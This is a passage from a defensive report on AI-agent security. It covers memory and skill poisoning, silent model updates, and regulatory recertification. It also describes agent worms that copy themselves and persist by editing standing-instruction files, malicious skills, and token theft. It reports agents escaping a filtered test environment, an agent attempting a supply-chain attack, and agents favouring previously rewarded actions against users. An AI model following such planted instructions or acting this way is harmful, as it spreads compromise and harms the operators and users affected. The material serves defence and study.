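The rows come from different tests, so only the change within each row means much. The models are also at least a generation old. The researchers supplied the harmful requests, so operators cannot use these figures to estimate how often an agent will behave harmfully during ordinary office work.

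Drift can also resemble bad business judgement. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's history linked an action with good feedback. In one example, a customer service agent that had earned high ratings for giving refunds began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. Leading models chose the previously rewarded action over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases.

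Saved skills are riskier than notes in one respect, because they tell the agent what to do step by step. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, a request for "the standard scripts" causes the same leak.

Researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods on sequences that alternated harmful and harmless tasks. Before the last three tasks, all harmless, they cleared everything except the saved skills. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 still caused harm in the final tasks. The test was harsh, since nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious. It was also limited to agents using the same model. For one agent, checking skills when it saved them and again when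 it reused them cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also removed some useful steps. A variant that tested repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them kept most of the safety gain and lost little usefulness.

### A different model under the same name

The procurement agent calls its model over a network, by name. Some names refer to a fixed version, and others to whichever version the provider currently offers. If the agent uses the second kind of name, the provider can replace the model overnight. A replacement that nobody tells the company about is a silent model update.

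Operators tune their instructions to the model they have, and the same words can work differently on its successor, even if the new model is better. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the same defences on two successive OpenAI models, though they did not study updates. One defence put markers around outside text and told the model not to form memories from it. GPT-5.4 saved the false memory in 69.6% of tests, and GPT-5.5 in 4.6%. Another defence used carefully optimised warnings. Under attacks adapted to that defence, GPT-5.4 saved the false memory in 2.6% of tests, and GPT-5.5 in 15.2%. Moving to the newer model would therefore have made an operator much safer with the first defence and less safe with the second, even if the instructions stayed the same.

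### What an old approval is worth

It makes sense to rely on the January approval in June only if the changes in between did not affect the relevant behaviour, and in several of the experiments above, they did affect it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about a similar fault in access control, where a system checks permissions only once, at start-up, and an attacker later exploits the outdated "allow" decision.

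One objection is that online software also changes all the time. The vendor of the company's finance system may release new code every day. The company cannot read that code, and it does not repeat its purchasing decision after each release. If that is acceptable, it seems arbitrary to demand new approval when an agent changes.

The usual reply is that programmers can read a code change line by line but have to measure a change in a model's behaviour. This seems right when a model is replaced, since nobody, including the model provider, can compare two sets of weights and list the invoices the new model will treat differently.

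Tests can also miss rare errors. Suppose the old model wrongly pays one invoice in 1,000 and the new one three in 1,000. A test of 500 invoices has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding no errors with the old model and about a 22% chance (0.997⁵⁰⁰) with the new one. The company could repeat its January test, get a perfect score again, and miss that the error rate had tripled.

The reply works less well for memory and skills, which are often plain text. Staff could read every new entry, which is probably worth doing for skills. But reading would not have revealed the false account number, because a false number looks like a true one. It also would not have helped much with the lessons that Zhao and colleagues studied, which were harmful only in combination.

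So the objection defeats a rule that every change needs a new approval, which would be unworkable anyway for an agent that writes notes all day. But somebody still has to decide in advance which changes matter and what to test when they happen.

### Fixed versions, repeated tests and clean copies

The simplest control is to pin the model, which means calling a fixed version and changing it only deliberately. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend the same for tools, using a list of approved tools and versions. Newer models have often been much better at resisting prompt injection, so an operator that stays on an old version gives up that protection. Providers also eventually retire old versions. Pinning the model does not control changes to the agent's memory.

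Operators can repeat tests to check for changes that pinning cannot prevent. A company might rerun its invoice tests every month and after any change to the model, tools or standing instructions. It would use a copy of the agent's current memory, because an agent with an empty memory may behave differently from the deployed one. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw an agent's powers. They also recommend comparing the agent's active goals with an approved baseline before it acts.

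Some events, such as adding a tool that can move money or failing a test, should require fresh approval. It is less clear who has the power to withdraw approval when several companies supply the parts. Jenkins and colleagues list this as an open research question, along with who watches for drift, what evidence justifies recertification, and when, if ever, certification can be a one-time event.

The operator can keep dated, checked copies of the agent's memory and restore one after an attack. Choosing the right copy is difficult, because a copy from day 37 already contains the false supplier record, while one from before day 1 lacks five weeks of useful notes. If each entry carries its date and source, staff can look for the bad note and whatever the agent later derived from it. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well such repairs work, especially once the agent starts learning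 again. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices a slow compromise, so the logs needed to trace it may already be gone.

### Rules for planned change

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to complete an initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a later change is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

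When a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent would create such a feedback loop if its favourable notes about a supplier led it to skip checks and then write more favourable notes.

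The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks makers to plan changes in more detail. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan list the intended changes, set out the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The FDA divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without applying again each time. According to Healthcare Dive, changes must follow the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA has already authorised such plans through all three of its review routes.

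Both schemes excuse changes that somebody assessed beforehand, but the FDA's settles the details more firmly. An FDA plan has to set out how the maker will test a change, and the regulator sees the plan first. Under the AI Act, much depends on how broadly the provider described expected changes in its initial assessment. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out that assessment itself. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that swaps the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether that is a substantial modification depends on whether the provider anticipated it in the assessment. The EU's AI Office is drafting guidelines, and Schnurr recommends criteria and worked examples like those for medical software. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple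 and Microsoft.

Neither scheme would do much for the procurement agent. It is not a medical device, and paying invoices probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk uses. The rules for those uses start to apply only in December 2027. Both schemes also depend on somebody knowing that a change has happened, and on day 1 nobody at the company knows.

The company could still borrow the FDA's format for its own rules. Its plan might allow a newer model from the same provider if it passes invoice and injection tests, with the pass mark set beforehand. The plan might also let the agent save notes on delivery times but never on bank details, and require a person to read each new skill. Any change outside the plan would need a new approval.

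A change plan for one AI system can miss effects on others. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The scoring system's maker releases an update, covered by its change plan, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its own maker validated it on, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

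## How attacks and failures spread between connected agents

The hospital's alarm system got worse because it relied on another system's scores. Connected agents rely on one another in several ways, and a problem in one can spread to others through at least four mechanisms. A single incident may involve more than one mechanism, but the mechanisms need different defences.

### Four mechanisms

A self-propagating message is a prompt injection that includes an instruction to pass it on. Suppose a supplier's agent has picked one up and sends the procurement agent a delivery notice. The last paragraph of the notice includes an instruction to copy that paragraph into every order confirmation. If the procurement agent complies, its next 40 confirmations carry the text to 40 more suppliers, whose agents may do the same. The attacker only had to write to one agent. Security researchers call this a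 worm, after the older programs that copy themselves from computer to computer.

Errors can spread without any attacker. For example, the procurement agent might misread a delivery note and record 1,000 valves when 100 arrived. A stock-planning agent could then find the figure in the shared records and cancel next month's order, and a budgeting agent could report a saving. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes loops in which agents repeatedly take in and reissue one another's outputs until a small mistake looks like a consensus.

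Such a loop formed in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's o3 model invented a 93-person contact list in mid-2025. Another agent, running Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

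The confused-deputy problem described earlier can also arise between two agents. The company's travel agent cannot reach the finance system, but the procurement agent can. An attacker plants a sentence in a hotel confirmation that makes the travel agent ask the procurement agent to settle an attached invoice. The procurement agent treats this as an authorised internal request and pays. Limiting the travel agent's permissions would not have prevented the payment. ASD's ACSC and its partners give a similar example in which a person outside the IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

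Many agents can also fail at once without exchanging anything, because they share a model, a tool or a supplier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If 300 companies' agents use the same invoice-reading tool, and an update makes it ignore decimal commas, all of them may pay €4,200 for a €42,00 invoice on the same morning. Shared weaknesses also make agreement between agents weaker evidence that they are right. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

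| Mechanism | What passes between agents | Does it need an attacker? | A step that interrupts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propagating message | An instruction that includes its own copying | Usually | Keep outside text out of new messages |
| Accepted error | A false statement | No | Compare the statement with the original record |
| Confused deputy | A request that uses another agent's permissions | Usually | Check who authorised each request |
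| Common-cause failure | Nothing | No | Release updates to a few agents first |

### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiology offers a simple model of how self-propagating messages spread. Call an agent infected while it holds the planted text and passes it on. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects when nearly all the others are still clean:

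*R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days until removal*

Suppose an infected procurement agent contacts 20 other agents a day and has a 5% chance of infecting each one, so it infects one a day on average. If staff remove the infection after two days, the agent will have infected two others on average, so *R* = 20 × 0.05 × 2 = 2. If they remove it after half a day, *R* = 0.5.

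An outbreak can keep growing only if *R* is above 1. With *R* = 2, one infected agent leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the tenth round adds about 1,000. With *R* = 0.5, each round is on average half the size of the last, and the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 agents, including the first. For any *R* below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − *R*), which is ten agents when *R* = 0.9. In this example, *R* equals 1 when removal happens after exactly one day.

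*R* is an average, so chance strongly affects the start of an outbreak. Even with *R* = 2, an outbreak that begins with one agent dies out about one time in five, because the first few infected agents happen to infect no others. Growth also slows as fewer uninfected agents remain. *Emergence* (2025), a review that partly covers epidemics, gives the share of a population that must be immune to prevent an epidemic as 1 − 1/*R*, which is half when *R* = 2. An operator is therefore safer if other operators choose resistant agents, but it has little control over that choice.

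Highly connected agents, or hubs, can make the estimate badly wrong. A wholesaler's agent that sends prices to thousands of customers is more likely than most to receive a worm, because so many agents write to it, and it then passes the worm to more agents than most. An average number of contacts misses this. In the threshold formula in *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025), the term for contacts is

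*(average of k² − average of k) / average of k*

where *k* is the number of partners an agent has. Squaring *k* gives the hubs their extra weight. The subtraction allows for the partner that passed on the infection, which cannot catch it again from the same agent.

If every agent has 20 partners, this term is (400 − 20)/20 = 19, close to the 20 contacts in the simple model. Now suppose 95% of agents have ten partners and 5% have 210. The average is still 20, but the average of *k²* is 2,300 and the term is 114. With a 5% daily chance of transmission to each partner and removal after half a day, *R* is about 2.9 instead of 0.5. The company would expect the outbreak to fade, but each round of infections would be nearly three times as large as the last. Hubs are the best place to start cleaning up because they contribute most to this term.

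### Worms in the laboratory

Researchers demonstrated the first self-spreading attacks on agents in 2024. Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, attacked email assistants. As *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) explains, these assistants automatically indexed incoming mail and retrieved parts of it when drafting new messages, so a planted prompt could end up in the assistant's own emails. In Prompt Infection, Lee and Tiwari spread instructions through direct messages between agents in one system. Agent Smith simulated up to a million agents that could process images and chatted in random pairs. A doctored image in one agent's memory reached almost all of them in about 30 rounds.

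*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated test network. The worm persuades an agent to edit the file that holds its standing instructions. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of every session, so the worm survives restarts and runs the attacker's command each time. It also adds itself to the agent's messages in shared channels.

A trial counted as a success only if the worm installed itself, ran its command after a restart and appeared in a later routine reply. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% across the five models. It succeeded most often, at 82%, when the infected agent recommended a malicious skill whose set-up steps installed the worm. When the worm spread as an ordinary message, agents reworded it as they passed it on. A "coordinator directive" might become a "peer suggestion", and chains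 averaged 3.0 steps out of a possible five. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 steps because the skill file stayed the same. Some agents also passed the worm on without running its command, so an operator watching only for damage would have missed them.

Zhang and colleagues then projected the worm's spread among 40,000 agents, with each infected agent meeting five others per cycle. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, the outbreak would level off with 37% to 58% of agents infected, because cleaned agents could be reinfected. The projection assumes that an infected agent tries as hard in every meeting as it could in the tests, which allowed three attempts of up to eight turns each. Real contacts may be much briefer. Still, the projection shows that cleaning infected agents is not enough when the worm spreads this easily. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the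 worm completely, but it was not switched on in any of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined.

A worm can spread between agents that never exchange messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never communicated directly and only read and wrote files that their users shared. A poisoned file made an assistant remember an attacker's goal and send its later files through the attacker's server, which added a fresh copy of the attack to them. In three simulated groups of 30 assistants, each starting with three poisoned files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of those using GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those using DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

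Early in these outbreaks, each infected assistant infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, though this range comes from only 12 runs. Transmission was uneven, much as it was with hubs: 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The main limit on the spread was how often a clean assistant opened an infected file. Once it did, it adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

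The "days until removal" in the simple model has to cover the files an agent has written as well as the agent itself. One document went on infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. If a company clears its agent's memory but leaves the document in a shared folder, the agent can be reinfected the next time it opens the file.

Blocking connections to unknown servers would stop the main version of this attack. The attack would then depend on the assistants reproducing the text from memory, which they do less accurately. Such blocks can fail, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a filtered test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

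Other studies found more routes. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that crossed between different agent frameworks through stored files, without anyone clicking on anything. It also reports that letting an agent read can be more dangerous than letting it write, which reverses the usual assumption about protecting data. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents spread goals and ideologies by openly persuading other agents to adopt them. The ideas did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. Such a warning is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but defences based on extra instructions did badly against adaptive attackers in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

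### How low the chance of transmission can go

The outbreaks above depend on agents that are fairly easy to infect, and some agents are much harder to infect. Willison (2026) reports a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above 0.05% would probably have produced at least one success. At 0.05%, an agent with 20 contacts a day would have to stay infected for 100 days before *R* reached 1.

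OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct prompt injection test after training against an automated attacker. If a worm's chance of transmission fell by the same factor, from 5% to about 0.8%, *R* in the two-day example would drop from 2 to 0.33. Choosing a more resistant model could therefore lower *R* as much as removing infections six times faster.

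However, neither result comes from a test of worms. The agent in the challenge had explicit rules against revealing secrets, and an attacker may find it easier to get an agent to copy a harmless-looking paragraph into a document. Attackers can also succeed by persisting. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 development runs to find an attack that spread through GPT-5.6 Luna. Its attempt on Grok 4.6 ended after 571 runs because of the cost, when about 20% of outbreaks were reaching a second assistant. Better models make worms more expensive to develop, but an attacker who has developed one can reuse it on every agent with the same model.

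### Cases outside the laboratory

Self-replicating text has started to appear outside experiments designed to produce it. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI found that while it was training its models against attacks, prompt injections emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, though they affected only simulated tools. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempted injections in 72 hours, which Reid and colleagues present as evidence that public data already contains such attacks. The count does not show how many agents obeyed them. The serious incidents so far have instead involved shared suppliers and stolen permissions.

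Customers of Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales websites, had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records. Drift used tokens to access those accounts. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy customer data from the accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

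The attackers presented the tokens themselves, so they did not need to deceive an agent, and even a company with excellent protection against prompt injection could have lost its data. This was a common-cause failure, made worse by the permissions the agent held. *R* is a poor guide to such an event because one supplier exposed hundreds of customers directly, without customers needing to infect one another.

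Malicious skills more closely resemble the laboratory attacks. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Zhang and colleagues note that ClawHub requires only an automated malware scan, with no human review. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. Many posed as useful tools and included instructions to install an extra program that stole users' passwords. Reid and colleagues also cite research in which instructions hidden in skills' documentation got past the defences of four major agent frameworks.

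Reviewing everything by hand is becoming harder. The share of tools on Model Context Protocol servers that show signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to UK AI Security Institute research cited by Reid and colleagues. Most of those tools came from coding agents.

LiteLLM is a popular software package that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. In March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload two tampered versions to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The tampered code searched any computer that installed it for passwords and cloud keys. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used, which attackers had compromised earlier. If the procurement agent's harness had automatically installed one of these versions, attackers could have stolen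 the agent's credentials before it read any email.

### Is this ordinary supply-chain risk?

Arguably, none of this is new. Worms are decades old, and attackers were stealing tokens and tampering with packages long before AI agents existed. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly advise organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". On this view, an operator should list its suppliers, pin the versions it uses, limit what each token can do and revoke tokens quickly.

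The Salesloft Drift and LiteLLM attacks were largely conventional security failures. The attackers used stolen credentials and ordinary code, and the same precautions would have reduced the harm whether or not the product contained an AI model. Agents did increase the potential harm, because they tend to hold credentials for many services at once.

This argument is less convincing for self-propagating messages and accepted errors, because supply-chain controls cover things that an organisation chooses to install. The procurement agent also reads delivery notices, price lists and shared documents, and no company keeps a list of approved text for these. A digital signature can confirm that a price list came from the supplier, but the supplier's own infected agent may have written it.

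This has a precedent in the viruses that spread through shared Word documents in the 1990s. They used macros, small programs inside the file, and users had not thought of documents as software either. But macros were a separate feature, so software makers could block them and still let people read the text. There is no equivalent way to block instructions to a language model while still letting it read text, for the reasons given in the discussion of prompt injection.

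Agents can also pass on a failure faster than a person can intervene, as Reid and colleagues point out. By contrast, a clerk who gets a strange request to forward a paragraph to every supplier has time to ask a colleague about it.

### Three tiers of control

How much a company can do about a spreading problem depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues' framework, written for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

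| Tier | Common rules | Procurement example | Who can act on a spreading problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The agent sends an invoice to the company's own budgeting agent | The company |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | The agent buys through a marketplace that sets message formats and conditions | Each company for its own agents, and the marketplace for traffic between them |
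| Open environment | Only standards that participants adopt voluntarily | The agent contacts an unknown supplier's agent that it found online | Each company for its own agents |

Suppose the company discovers a worm in its procurement agent. Under singular governance, it can stop all its agents, read their logs, clear their memories and restart them. This may be slow and expensive, but nobody else has to agree to it.

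In a marketplace, the company can stop only its own agent. The suppliers hold their own logs, so the company may not be able to find out where the worm came from or which agents have it now. Jenkins and colleagues note that human oversight faces the same obstacle when another party controls the logs a supervisor needs. To reverse a payment or recall a file, the company has to ask the recipient or go through a dispute process, and both move at human speed. Testing is also harder because the company can't put the suppliers' agents in its own sandbox to see how they behave together.

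A marketplace operator can make up for some of this by requiring every participant to report incidents, watching for the same text in many companies' messages, and pausing traffic when something looks wrong. In an open environment, nobody has the authority to do these things. Reid and colleagues advise companies there to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile, and either to restrict their own agents to narrow tasks or to deal only with agents that follow verifiable shared standards.

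In the spread model, a company can lower the chance that its agent catches or passes on a worm and shorten the time it takes to remove an infection, but it cannot control how long other companies take. If a supplier needs two weeks to clean its agent, the procurement agent may receive the same message every day until then.

Deliberate links between different companies' agents are still uncommon, so this is partly a warning about the near future. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with industry in mid-2026 that few organisations were intentionally connecting agents, even across their own departments. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are people. Agents more often interact indirectly, through shared documents, calendars and code, the kind of contact that *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated.

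A company can also misjudge which tier it is in. For example, it may design a service for human suppliers and classify it under singular governance, but a supplier may then connect its own agent. The tier can also change while an agent is running. In a demonstration that Reid and colleagues describe, the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. The agent, which had dealt only with known parties, was then taking instructions from the open internet through a connection its operator had not approved.

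## Limiting the damage an agent can do

A company can limit what its own agent can do, even though it cannot patch the model inside it or fix other companies' agents. Resilience by design means accepting that some attacks and mistakes will get through and limiting their consequences in advance, so that a false invoice might cost the company €500 instead of €500,000.

Such limits reduce the damage a successful attack can do, while preventive controls make success less likely. If a detector stops 99% of injections, each one it misses can still cause as much loss as before. A payment limit in the finance system restricts how much the agent can pay out even when an injection succeeds. Because ordinary code enforces the limit whatever the model outputs, it also works against honest mistakes and attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

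### The guidance of May 2026

The procurement example comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six agencies that wrote it, announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes.

| Class of risk | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
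| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everybody's meetings, not only those of the user who asked |
| Design and configuration | The operator sets the agent up insecurely | A support agent relies on a permission check from start-up, which an attacker later exploits to reach customers' accounts |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent with the goal of maximising uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots |
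| Structural | Links between agents and tools magnify a small fault | Agents keep passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why something happened | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each holds only part of the record |

Much of the agencies' advice, such as minimal permissions and separate networks, would also suit human accounts. Some is specific to agents, including preventing an agent from changing its own privileges and setting it to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

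The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. Until standards and test methods mature, they want operators to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For example, a company that followed this advice would accept slower payments so that it could stop them.

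The guidance does not rank its measures or estimate how much harm each one prevents, and some look weaker than others. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but those agents may all share the same weakness. The guidance also recommends safeguards for high-stakes actions, which operators would not need if they followed the low-risk rule. The agencies may have expected many operators to ignore that rule, since they note that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence.

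The UK's NCSC, another of the six agencies, published interim advice on 20 August 2026. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the advice to a government-backed safety assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances of agents acting autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious instance, an agent tried and failed to carry out a supply-chain attack on an open-source project.

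The NCSC's advice is more flexible than the joint guidance. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that an operator should first decide how much autonomy the task needs and how much risk it will accept, then choose controls to match. The operator should write down which actions are prohibited and should not rely on instructions to the model to enforce those limits. The advice does not rule out higher-risk uses, but it calls for human oversight and technical limits on them. Formal guidance will replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

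### Least privilege, checked at every action

To apply least privilege, the company lists the procurement agent's tasks and grants only the permissions they require. The agent may read supplier email, look up purchase orders and request payments to accounts already on file. It may not create a supplier, change a bank account or read the personnel files on the same server.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. For example, an agent that can both read contracts and email new suppliers can send a contract to an attacker. The company therefore has to review an agent's permissions together.

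Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to static software. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can set minimum permissions when an agent's actions are not fully predictable at deployment. The joint guidance's partial answer is to start with narrow access and widen it in phases as test results come in. The agent will sometimes fail at a legitimate task because it lacks a permission, but this usually does less harm than granting too much access.

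The next measure is to check permission at each action instead of once at start-up. For a payment of €480, the check could work like this:

1. The model outputs a request to pay a supplier €480.
2. The harness sends the request to a policy decision point, a central service that holds the company's rules.
3. The service checks which agent is asking, which task it is working on, whether the account is on file and how much the agent has already paid that day.
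4. The service allows the payment, refuses it or refers it to a person.
5. The finance system pays only if it receives a fresh approval for that supplier and that amount.

With this arrangement, staff can withdraw a permission and the change applies to the agent's next request. However, every agent depends on the central service, which makes it a new point of failure. If the service goes down, the safe default is for the agents to stop, and the company then needs another way to pay its suppliers.

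Such a check can only confirm that a payment is within the rules. A false invoice for €480 from a genuine supplier would pass, as would an honest mistake of the same size.

### Credentials, identities and delegation

All these checks work only if the finance system identifies who is making a request, and often it doesn't. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes people sharing their passwords with agents and operators giving them keys that stay valid for a long time. These keys are often stored unprotected in settings files and logs.

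Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If a token expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in yesterday's log cannot use it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key that the rightful user keeps, so a copy of the token alone is useless. Either measure could have reduced the harm in the Salesloft Drift attack, in which the thieves used stolen tokens for ten days. The NCSC suggests going further and keeping credentials away from the agent altogether. According to Turner, a proxy (a program between the agent and the service) can add the credential to each request.

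None of this stops an agent from misusing its own access. An agent that follows a planted instruction will use a valid ten-minute token to carry it out.

The joint guidance and the NCSC both recommend giving every agent its own identity, separate from any person's. Otherwise, if an agent working for a clerk called Maria approves a payment, the logs show that Maria approved it. The company also has to record who delegated what. If Maria asks the procurement agent to handle the day's invoices, and it passes one to a second agent that reads scanned documents, the record would list Maria, the procurement agent and the reading agent in order, with the purpose and expiry time of each delegation.

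Each step in the chain should keep or reduce the available rights and never add to them. For any request, that gives

*effective rights = the requester's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ what the task needs*

where ∩ means "only what appears in both". The procurement agent may be allowed to pay €500, but if the person asking has no right to make payments, neither does the agent while it works for that person. This would stop the travel agent in the earlier confused-deputy example. When it asked the procurement agent to settle an invoice, the request would carry the travel agent's rights, which don't include payments. The rule only works if the chain survives every hand-over between systems, and NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that is meant to achieve this.

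NIST is working out how existing identity standards can support such arrangements. Its candidates include OAuth, which issues tokens that grant limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs a cryptographic identity. Booth and colleagues also list basic open questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to link an agent's action to a person's authorisation.

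*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments, but on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it still asks for help in deciding the scope. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new name for AI.) The planned work starts with agents inside a single enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore help the company identify its own procurement agent before it helped with an unknown supplier's agent.

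### Separation between systems

Separation limits how far an attacker can get from one compromised agent. The NCSC advises running every agent in a sandbox and blocking network connections by default. Turner describes the NCSC's four-level scale for network access, which runs from no restrictions to no outside connections at all, with the model hosted locally. The procurement agent can't meet the strictest level because it has to read email, but it could work without the open web and connect only to the mail server, the finance system and the model provider.

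The company can also divide the work between agents. One agent reads suppliers' emails and has no access to payments, while another requests payments and never sees an email. As with CaMeL, the data passed between them must be tightly limited. If the first agent can send only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, an attacker can falsify those fields but cannot insert an instruction. The payment agent can then check each field against the company's own records.

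The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents should have no write access to logs, so that a compromised agent cannot delete the record of what it did. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their sandboxes, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each one still works.

### How much a payment limit saves

Suppose that an attacker gains control of the procurement agent and that nobody notices for six hours. The agent can make at most 40 payments an hour, and the finance system caps each payment at €5,000. The largest possible loss is

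*payments per hour × cap per payment × hours until someone stops the agent*

or 40 × €5,000 × 6 = €1.2 million. If the company lowers the cap to €500, the figure falls to €120,000. The agent is exactly as easy to deceive as before.

Now suppose that the finance system also holds every payment for eight hours before releasing it. When staff discover the attack after six hours, even the earliest false payment is still waiting and they can cancel it. With a delay, the company permanently loses only the payments that have already gone out:

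*unrecoverable loss = payments per hour × cap × (hours until stopped − hours of delay)*

If the delay is longer than the time until someone stops the agent, the loss is zero.

| Cap per payment | Delay | Loss if staff stop the agent after 6 hours | Loss after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | None | €1,200,000 | €2,000,000 |
| €500 | None | €120,000 | €200,000 |
| €5,000 | 8 hours | €0 | €400,000 |
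| €500 | 8 hours | €0 | €40,000 |

Six hours is a plausible assumption. AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 54.5% of companies surveyed by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates needed hours to detect and stop an agent that exceeded its limits.

These figures hold only if the finance system enforces the limit of 40 payments an hour. If 40 is just the agent's usual pace, an attacker could make thousands of small payments instead. Staff who discover the attack after six hours have 240 payments to cancel and only two hours before the first goes out, so they need a way to freeze all of them at once. The agent must not hold credentials that can undo the freeze or shorten the delay. The company should also hold the payments in its own system during the delay, since it may not be able to recall a bank transfer once it is sent.

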